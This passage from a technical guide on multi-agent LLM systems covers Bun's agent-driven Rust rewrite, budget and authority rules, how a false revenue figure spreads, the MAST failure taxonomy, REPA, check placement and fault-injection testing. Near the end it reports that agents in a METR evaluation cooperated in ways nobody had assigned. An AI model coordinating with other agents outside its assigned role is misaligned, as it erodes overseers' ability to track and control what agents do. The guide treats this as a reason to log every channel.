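Kelley (2026), Zig's creator, disputes that this was enough. He asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* why tests that missed so many bugs in the old code should catch them in a million lines of new code that no person had reviewed. This is a fair objection. The tests can show that the two versions behave alike in the cases they cover, but the old version passed them despite the bugs that led to the rewrite. Rust's compiler is a different kind of check, but it missed the memory error that the reviewer found.

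Sumner says that Claude Code has used the new version since June and that hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026), a programmer, examined his own copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number newer than the latest official release, which supports the claim that Anthropic had switched.

The project had no comparison with a single agent, so it doesn't show how much the 64 copies contributed beyond speed. The job was also unusually easy to divide and check. Each new file had an original to follow, the compiler produced a list of about 16,000 errors that software could sort by file, and the tests existed before the work began.

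### Who may spend, act, override and stop

Written instructions are not enough to control what agents use or change. Some of Bun's tests start about 10,000 processes or write gigabytes to disk, and Sumner found that they needed stronger isolation than instructions could provide. He had the operating system limit their memory and processor use, but the machine still ran out of disk space several times.

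The software that runs the agents should enforce the budget. VMAO limits each worker to 50 tool calls and ten minutes by default, and the whole job to three rounds and a million tokens. Some jobs still used 1.1 million tokens, probably because the software checks the total only after each round. A stricter system would reserve tokens before starting each worker, and wouldn't start one that the remaining budget couldn't cover.

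*HTN-Orchestrate* gives its orchestrator three choices: start a worker, wait for one that is still running, or end the job. The orchestrator can see the remaining budget and a list of active assignments, which helps it avoid giving the same work to two agents. For the CorpX job, a builder could divide the decisions like this:

| Decision | Who decides | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Start a worker or try again | Orchestrator | The software has enough budget left |
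| Reject a worker's finding | Orchestrator | It gives a reason and a source, and the original finding stays in the record |
| Increase the budget | A person | The request lists the questions still open |
| Send, publish or delete something | A person | The software first checks whether the action has already happened |
| End the job | Orchestrator, software or a person | The answer lists every unanswered sub-question |

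The rule about rejected findings matters most when the orchestrator is stronger than its workers. It may reject a worker's correct figure of $412 million because it learned the $437 million from a news story during training. If it has to cite a source, it can't override the audited accounts from memory. The final answer should also include both figures and the reason for choosing one, so that readers can see the conflict.

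## Finding where an error entered and stopping its spread

Suppose the worker with CorpX's slide deck reports revenue of $437 million and leaves out the note about the subsidiary. The orchestrator copies the figure into its plan and asks a second agent to forecast next year's revenue at 5 percent growth. That agent calculates $459 million. A third agent writes in the final report that revenue rose 9 percent, from $400 million to $437 million, and should reach $459 million next year. Using the audited figure of $412 million, growth would be 3 percent and the forecast would be $433 million.

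The summary, the plan, the calculation and the report now all agree on the figure, but they all rely on one slide, so their agreement isn't independent support. Checking each step separately doesn't reveal the error, because the summary matches the slide, the arithmetic is right, and the report matches both. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) explains more generally that failures can come from interactions between parts that each work as designed, so a system also needs a check of the whole.

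*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar failure in a pipeline of agents that estimated probabilities for a prediction market. The later agents settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier agents had found any real evidence.

### How a repeated claim gains acceptance

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, count an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output states the claim or depends on it. The agent that calculated $459 million has therefore adopted the false revenue figure, even if it never states that figure and a search of its messages for "437" would find nothing.

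In their model, every agent that holds the claim has one chance per round to pass it to each agent that reads its output, and succeeds with probability β. An agent that reads n such outputs adopts the claim with probability

1 − (1 − β)ⁿ.

Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 for teams in a decentralized layout. At that rate, one message persuades an agent 37 percent of the time, and three messages persuade it 75 percent of the time, even if all three repeat the same slide. Estimates of δ, the rate at which agents drop the claim each round, were only 0 to 2.5 percent across four team layouts, so an adopted claim almost never disappeared. They fitted β and δ to the same curves that the model then reproduces, so the model describes those teams but has not been tested as a forecast for others.

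The model also gives a warning sign for early growth, βρ > δ, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the table recording which agent reads which. If five agents all read one another, ρ is 4, and at these rates a false claim will spread. In a one-way pipeline ρ is 0, so the test gives no warning, though a false figure can still pass from the first agent to the last.

Xie and colleagues add a layer of software that tracks where each claim came from and intervenes when a false one starts to spread. The layer doesn't change which agents talk to each other. They report that it kept the error out of the final result in at least 89 percent of runs.

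A builder can start more simply by labeling each claim with its document and page, and requiring any agent that repeats the claim or calculates from it to copy the label. Software can then count sources instead of mentions. For CorpX, it would find four mentions and one source, which shows that nobody has confirmed the figure, though it could still be correct. The source count can still be too high if, for example, a news article took its figure from the slide deck.

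### The failures in MAST

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known attempt to list what goes wrong in these systems, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). The study began with 150 traces (full records of a system's run) from frameworks including ChatDev and MetaGPT. Six expert annotators started without a fixed list and formed categories from the failures they saw. Several of them then labelled the same traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

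Reading traces by hand is slow, so they gave OpenAI's o1 model the definitions and some examples and had it label traces. Its labels matched the human ones 94 percent of the time (kappa 0.77). The full collection has 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. The table shows each type of failure as a share of all the failures found.

| Group | Failure | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeats a finished step | 15.7 |
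| | Doesn't recognise when to stop | 12.4 |
| | Disobeys the task instructions | 11.8 |
| | Loses earlier parts of the conversation | 2.8 |
| | Disobeys its role | 1.5 |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acts differently from its own reasoning | 13.2 |
| | Drifts away from the task | 7.4 |
| | Doesn't ask about something unclear | 6.8 |
| | Restarts the conversation | 2.2 |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9 |
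| | Withholds information | 0.85 |
| Checking the result (23.5%) | Checks wrongly | 9.1 |
| | Checks partly or not at all | 8.2 |
| | Stops too early | 6.2 |

The shares add up to 100 percent, so 15.7 percent is the share of failures that were repeated steps (about one in six), not the share of runs that contained a repeated step.

These shares don't reliably predict how a different kind of system will fail. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations depend on the agents sharing a process, and don't arise when each agent has its own context. Those three make up a fifth of the failures in the table. *Maat* (2026) notes that the percentages have also changed between revisions of the MAST paper. MAST is more useful as a checklist for reading traces.

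A common failure may also do little harm. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used the MAST categories to compare failed and successful traces from three newer models. Wrong checks had the largest difference in frequency between the two groups. They appeared in 66 percent of failed traces and 14 percent of successful ones for Gemini 3 Flash, 83 and 43 percent for Kimi K2, and 94 and 50 percent for GPT-OSS-120B. Part of this difference is expected, because a run that approves a wrong result contains a wrong check almost by definition.

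Cemri and colleagues also tried to fix two systems. In ChatDev, they first rewrote the role descriptions, for example so that only the senior agent could end a conversation. They then changed the workflow so that work went back for revision, up to a limit, until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that every review comment had been addressed. In AG2, a framework for conversations between agents, they first added a section on checking to the prompt, then tried a new team of a problem solver, a coder and a verifier. The table shows the success rates in percent.

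| System and task | Original | Better prompts | New workflow or team |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, writing whole programs | 25.0 | 34.4 | 40.6 |
| ChatDev, short functions (HumanEval) | 89.6 | 90.3 | 91.5 |
| AG2 with GPT-4, maths problems | 84.8 | 89.8 | 85.5 |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, maths problems | 84.3 | 89.0 | 88.8 |

ChatDev's seemingly large gains on whole programs amount to a few tasks out of 32. It went from 8 successes to 11 and then 13, so the best version still failed on 19. For AG2, a better prompt did at least as well as a new team, so prompts are worth fixing first, though neither kind of fix made ChatDev reliable.

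### Where conflicting figures disappear

Withheld information has the smallest share in the table, probably in part because it is hard to detect. An annotator can't tell that a message omits a figure without knowing what the agent had read. Zhang and colleagues, whose study supplied the CorpX example, solved this by planting the conflicts themselves. They took 11 tasks in which agents review a company's documents and report warning signs, and created 73 conflicts by changing a number in some documents but not in others.

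GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 did every task twice in each of three arrangements, with similar spending. In the first, one agent did everything. In the second, a lead agent could both read the documents itself and start workers. In the third, the lead could not read the documents and relied on reports from workers, each of which had its own share of them. The table shows what happened in the 438 chances to find a conflict in each arrangement (73 conflicts, three models and two runs).

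| Stage | One agent | Optional workers | Mandatory workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents read both figures | 220 | 275 | 301 |
| The lead or single agent had both | 220 | 240 | 107 |
| The final report contained both | 80 | 113 | 69 |
| The report flagged the conflict | 71 | 106 | 58 |

Mandatory workers read both figures most often but flagged the fewest conflicts. Most of the loss happened when they wrote their reports, which contained both figures in only about a third of the cases where the workers had read both. The single agent had both figures in its context 220 times but put both in the report only 80 times, so one large context doesn't solve the problem either.

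The team flagged more conflicts than a single agent only when one worker had read both figures. In those cases, the team flagged 34.2 percent of conflicts, compared with 22.5 percent for a single agent on the same conflicts. When two workers had read one figure each, the team flagged 10.0 percent and the single agent 18.9 percent. A worker that sees only one of the figures has nothing to indicate that it is important.

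The lead missed some conflicts even when it had received both figures. It flagged 72.2 percent of such conflicts when one worker had supplied both figures, but only 17.1 percent (6 of 35) when the figures came from separate workers. A worker that notices a conflict is likely to report both figures and point out that they differ, which leaves the lead little to do, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that leads are bad at comparing reports.

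All three models did best with optional workers, but the workers don't seem to explain this for the two GPT models. For each of those models, workers reported both figures in only 1 of 146 cases. Haiku's workers contributed much more, and Haiku flagged 30.1 percent of conflicts with optional workers, compared with 15.8 percent alone. With 11 tasks and two runs per model, the smaller differences could be due to chance. The mandatory arrangement also changed several things at once by forcing the lead to delegate, dividing the documents and stopping the lead from reading them.

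It helps to bring the figures together so that catching a conflict doesn't depend on a worker noticing it. If the workers list every figure they find in one shared format, a program can flag any item that has different values for the same period. Workers can also share the documents most likely to conflict, such as CorpX's accounts and its slide deck.

### Predicting how far an error will spread

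Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, use the behaviour of individual agents to try to predict how an error will spread. Their method, REPA, runs the same question twice, once as usual and once with a planted error. Another model scores from 0 to 1 how much each agent's input and output changed between the runs. It gives separate scores for factual errors, hallucinations, departures from the source and irrelevance.

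REPA uses these scores to estimate two matrices for every agent:

change in input = A × changes in what the agent receives

change in output = M × change in input

If there is only one kind of error, A and M can be single numbers. Suppose M is 0.9 for the worker that reads the slide deck, 0.8 for the agent that calculates the forecast and 0.5 for the writer, and A is 1 throughout. An error planted in the worker's input then reaches the report at 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36 of its original size. If the writer also reads the worker's summary directly, that path adds 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which more than doubles the predicted effect, to 0.81.

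Yu and colleagues tested this with three Qwen models in six kinds of workflow, including a pipeline, a vote, a debate and a hierarchy. REPA's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.85 with the measured effects, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for a simpler method that predicts the final change from the planted one without using the steps in between. REPA's average error in predicting the size of the effect was 0.22 to 0.24, barely better than the simpler method's 0.25 to 0.26, so it is better suited to ranking designs than to estimating how much damage an error will do. It also predicts changes in the text, which do not necessarily make the final answer wrong.

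In the same experiments, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, averaged over the six workflows, when the planted error was in material that all the agents received. It fell by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received the error. The largest model was the most accurate without planted errors, but it still lost 21 to 33 points in these workflows when all its agents received the same error. Agents are much less likely to correct an error that they all started from than an error that only one of them has seen.

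REPA can also help to find a faulty agent. The agent whose work declined most may only have received bad input, so REPA subtracts the part of each agent's decline that earlier agents' declines explain. Suppose the calculating agent's work declines by 0.6 and the writer's by 0.5, and past runs suggest that 70 percent of the calculating agent's decline carries over to the writer. That accounts for 0.42 of the writer's decline and leaves only 0.08, so the writer is probably not the source.

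To test this, Yu and colleagues disabled one agent and tried to identify it. REPA found it 77 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for picking the agent with the largest change. In a related test, they disabled some agents' functions, which lowered accuracy to about 17 percent, and then restored the prompt of one agent chosen by REPA. Accuracy rose to about 31 percent, close to the undamaged system's 32 percent. A disabled agent is easier to find than one that is slightly wrong, so real faults may be harder to locate.

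They also used REPA to choose one agent to receive retrieved documents. This raised accuracy by an average of 19 points over a system with no retrieval and used 16 percent more tokens. Giving documents to every agent used nearly twice as many tokens as giving them only to the chosen one. With the 14-billion-parameter model, giving them to one agent was clearly less accurate than giving them to all, but with the other two models it was within a few points or slightly more accurate.

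REPA needs about 100 paired measurements per agent for stable estimates, and the scoring model makes errors of its own. Someone building a three-agent system may learn enough by planting a few errors and reading the results.

### Where to put checks

Suppose a job has five steps, each right 95 percent of the time, and one wrong step ruins the result. The job succeeds 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵). A check after each step that catches and repairs 80 percent of errors raises each step's accuracy to 99 percent and the job's success rate to 95 percent. If the checker shares half of the model's blind spots, and so catches only 40 percent of errors, those figures are 97 and 86 percent.

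| Checks | Job succeeds (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 77 |
| After the first step only, repairs 80% of errors | 81 |
| After every step, repairs 80% | 95 |
| After every step, repairs 40% | 86 |
| After every step, repairs 80% but spoils 2% of right results | 86 |
| On the final result only, repairs 80% of wrong results | 95 |

A checker that spoils one right result in 50 does as much damage here as one that misses half the errors. Most steps are right to begin with, so the checker has many more chances to spoil a result than to repair one.

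In the last row, one check at the end does as well as five along the way, which may be surprising. To do so, the final check must be as good as the earlier ones, although its job is harder. A checker that sees only CorpX's final report has three figures that agree and no slide deck to compare them with. Even if it finds the error, the plan, the calculation and the text must all be redone. A check of the worker's summary needs only the two documents and happens before anything else depends on the figure.

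*The Ineliminable Anchor* matches each of MAST's three groups of failures with a place to check: the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the conditions for calling the job finished. Before work starts on CorpX, software can confirm that the brief names a company, a year and a definition of revenue. At the handoff, it can reject a summary with missing fields. At the end, a checker with the audited accounts can compare the report against them.

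*Maat* combines a rule about missing fields with one that checks whether names and other details stay the same between handoffs. In the CorpX example, the false figure stays the same throughout, so a consistency rule would pass it. At least one check therefore has to compare the figure with the documents.

If the budget allows only one check besides the final one, it should go where the most later work depends on the result and the checker can still see the evidence, which here is the worker's summary.

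### A million steps without an error

Checks after every step are most valuable in very long jobs. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes at least 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 99.9 percent of moves right would make about a thousand mistakes.

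The MAKER system makes a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini for every move. The model receives the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the resulting position, which the software passes to the next call. The calls don't carry a history of the game, so the context never grows.

MAKER then holds a vote on each move. The software keeps sampling answers until one has k more votes than any other. If the model is right with probability p and all its wrong answers are the same, the right answer wins with probability

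1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

The chance of completing the puzzle is this number raised to the power of the number of moves. With p = 0.999, taking a single answer per move gives practically no chance of completing it. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 35 percent, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9 percent. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and MAKER solved the puzzle without an error.

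The steps have to be tiny because the software compares the answers exactly. Two correct samples of one move will match, but a longer sequence is more likely to contain a mistake. If each move is right 99 percent of the time, the paper's formula implies that asking for 100 moves at once makes the whole job nearly three times as expensive, and asking for 1,000 makes it about 23,000 times as expensive. With one move per call, the cost grows only slightly faster than the length of the job.

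The errors also have to be largely independent. If the model gives the wrong answer more often than the right one on even one move, the wrong answer will probably win the vote, and requiring a larger lead makes this more likely. With p = 0.4 and a lead of three, the right answer wins only 23 percent of the time. To check for this before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random moves, and no move was wrong both times. By contrast, the repeated samples in the section on choosing models nearly always contained the same mistakes. GPT-4.1-mini had the strategy in its prompt and mostly made occasional slips, whereas a model that lacks a fact will get it wrong every time.

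Some moves were still unusually hard, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. To reduce errors shared between votes, the software threw away any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for shorter ones. Repairing the format instead of discarding the answer led to more moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Bad formatting was often a sign that the reasoning was wrong too, so builders should be careful with software that quietly fixes a model's output.

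The puzzle suits this method unusually well. A short program can solve it, the prompt already contained the strategy, and each move has one right answer. Meyerson and colleagues say this tests execution rather than insight, and leave open which real jobs people can divide into such small steps. The method might work for copying figures from 10,000 invoices. It would not help decide which of CorpX's revenue figures to trust, because samples based on the slide deck alone would all give the same wrong figure.

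### Planting an error on purpose

A builder can test how a system handles a false figure by planting one. The test should use questions that the system normally answers correctly, so that a wrong answer probably comes from the planted error. The error should also be plausible. For CorpX, the builder could change the worker's summary to give $437 million as the audited figure. A revenue of $9 trillion would be too easy to catch. The examiner in the section on cross-examination likewise caught deliberate falsehoods more easily than real mistakes.

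The system then runs several times on each summary, the original and the altered one, because its answers vary from run to run. A third set of runs, with a harmless change such as a reworded sentence, shows how often the final answer changes anyway.

During each run, the software should log every claim with its source document and page, the agent that first reported it and any earlier claims it depends on. Investigators can then find the first message that contains a false figure and the first agent that used it. The log should cover every channel the agents can use to exchange text, since METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a July evaluation had cooperated in ways nobody had assigned.

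The next step is to remove one agent at a time and compare the final answers. Suppose the CorpX system has a worker for the slide deck, a worker for the accounts and a reviewer, and gives these results:

| Run | Revenue in the report | Forecast in the report |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | $412 million | $433 million |
| False figure in the deck worker's summary | $437 million | $459 million |
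| The same, without the deck worker | $412 million | $433 million |
| The same, without the accounts worker | $437 million | $459 million |
| The same, without the reviewer | $437 million | $459 million |

The third row confirms the path of the error. The last two rows are more useful because they show where the system failed to correct it. With the false figure present, the answer is the same with or without the accounts worker, so the orchestrator must be ignoring the one report that could have corrected the figure. The reviewer doesn't catch the error either. The accounts worker and the reviewer may still be useful for other questions, so the builder should repeat the test with different errors before removing them permanently.

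Removing an agent also removes whatever it did well. If the job fails without the forecasting agent, that doesn't show the agent caused an error. Keeping the agent and replacing its output with a correct version is often more informative. Removing agents one at a time can also miss an error that two of them share, because the false figure still arrives through the other one. The log shows which claims have the same source, so the builder can remove or correct them together.

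The same false figure should also go into a document that all the agents read. If the system recovers from an error in one summary but not from one in a shared document, as in the experiments with REPA, it needs a second source, because adding reviewers who read the same document probably won't help.

Small tests can mislead here too. If the system is right in 45 of 50 normal runs but only 35 of 50 runs with a planted error, the error probably did harm. A drop from 45 to 42 could easily be chance. The planted errors are worth keeping because the builder can use them again whenever a prompt, a model or the order of the agents changes.
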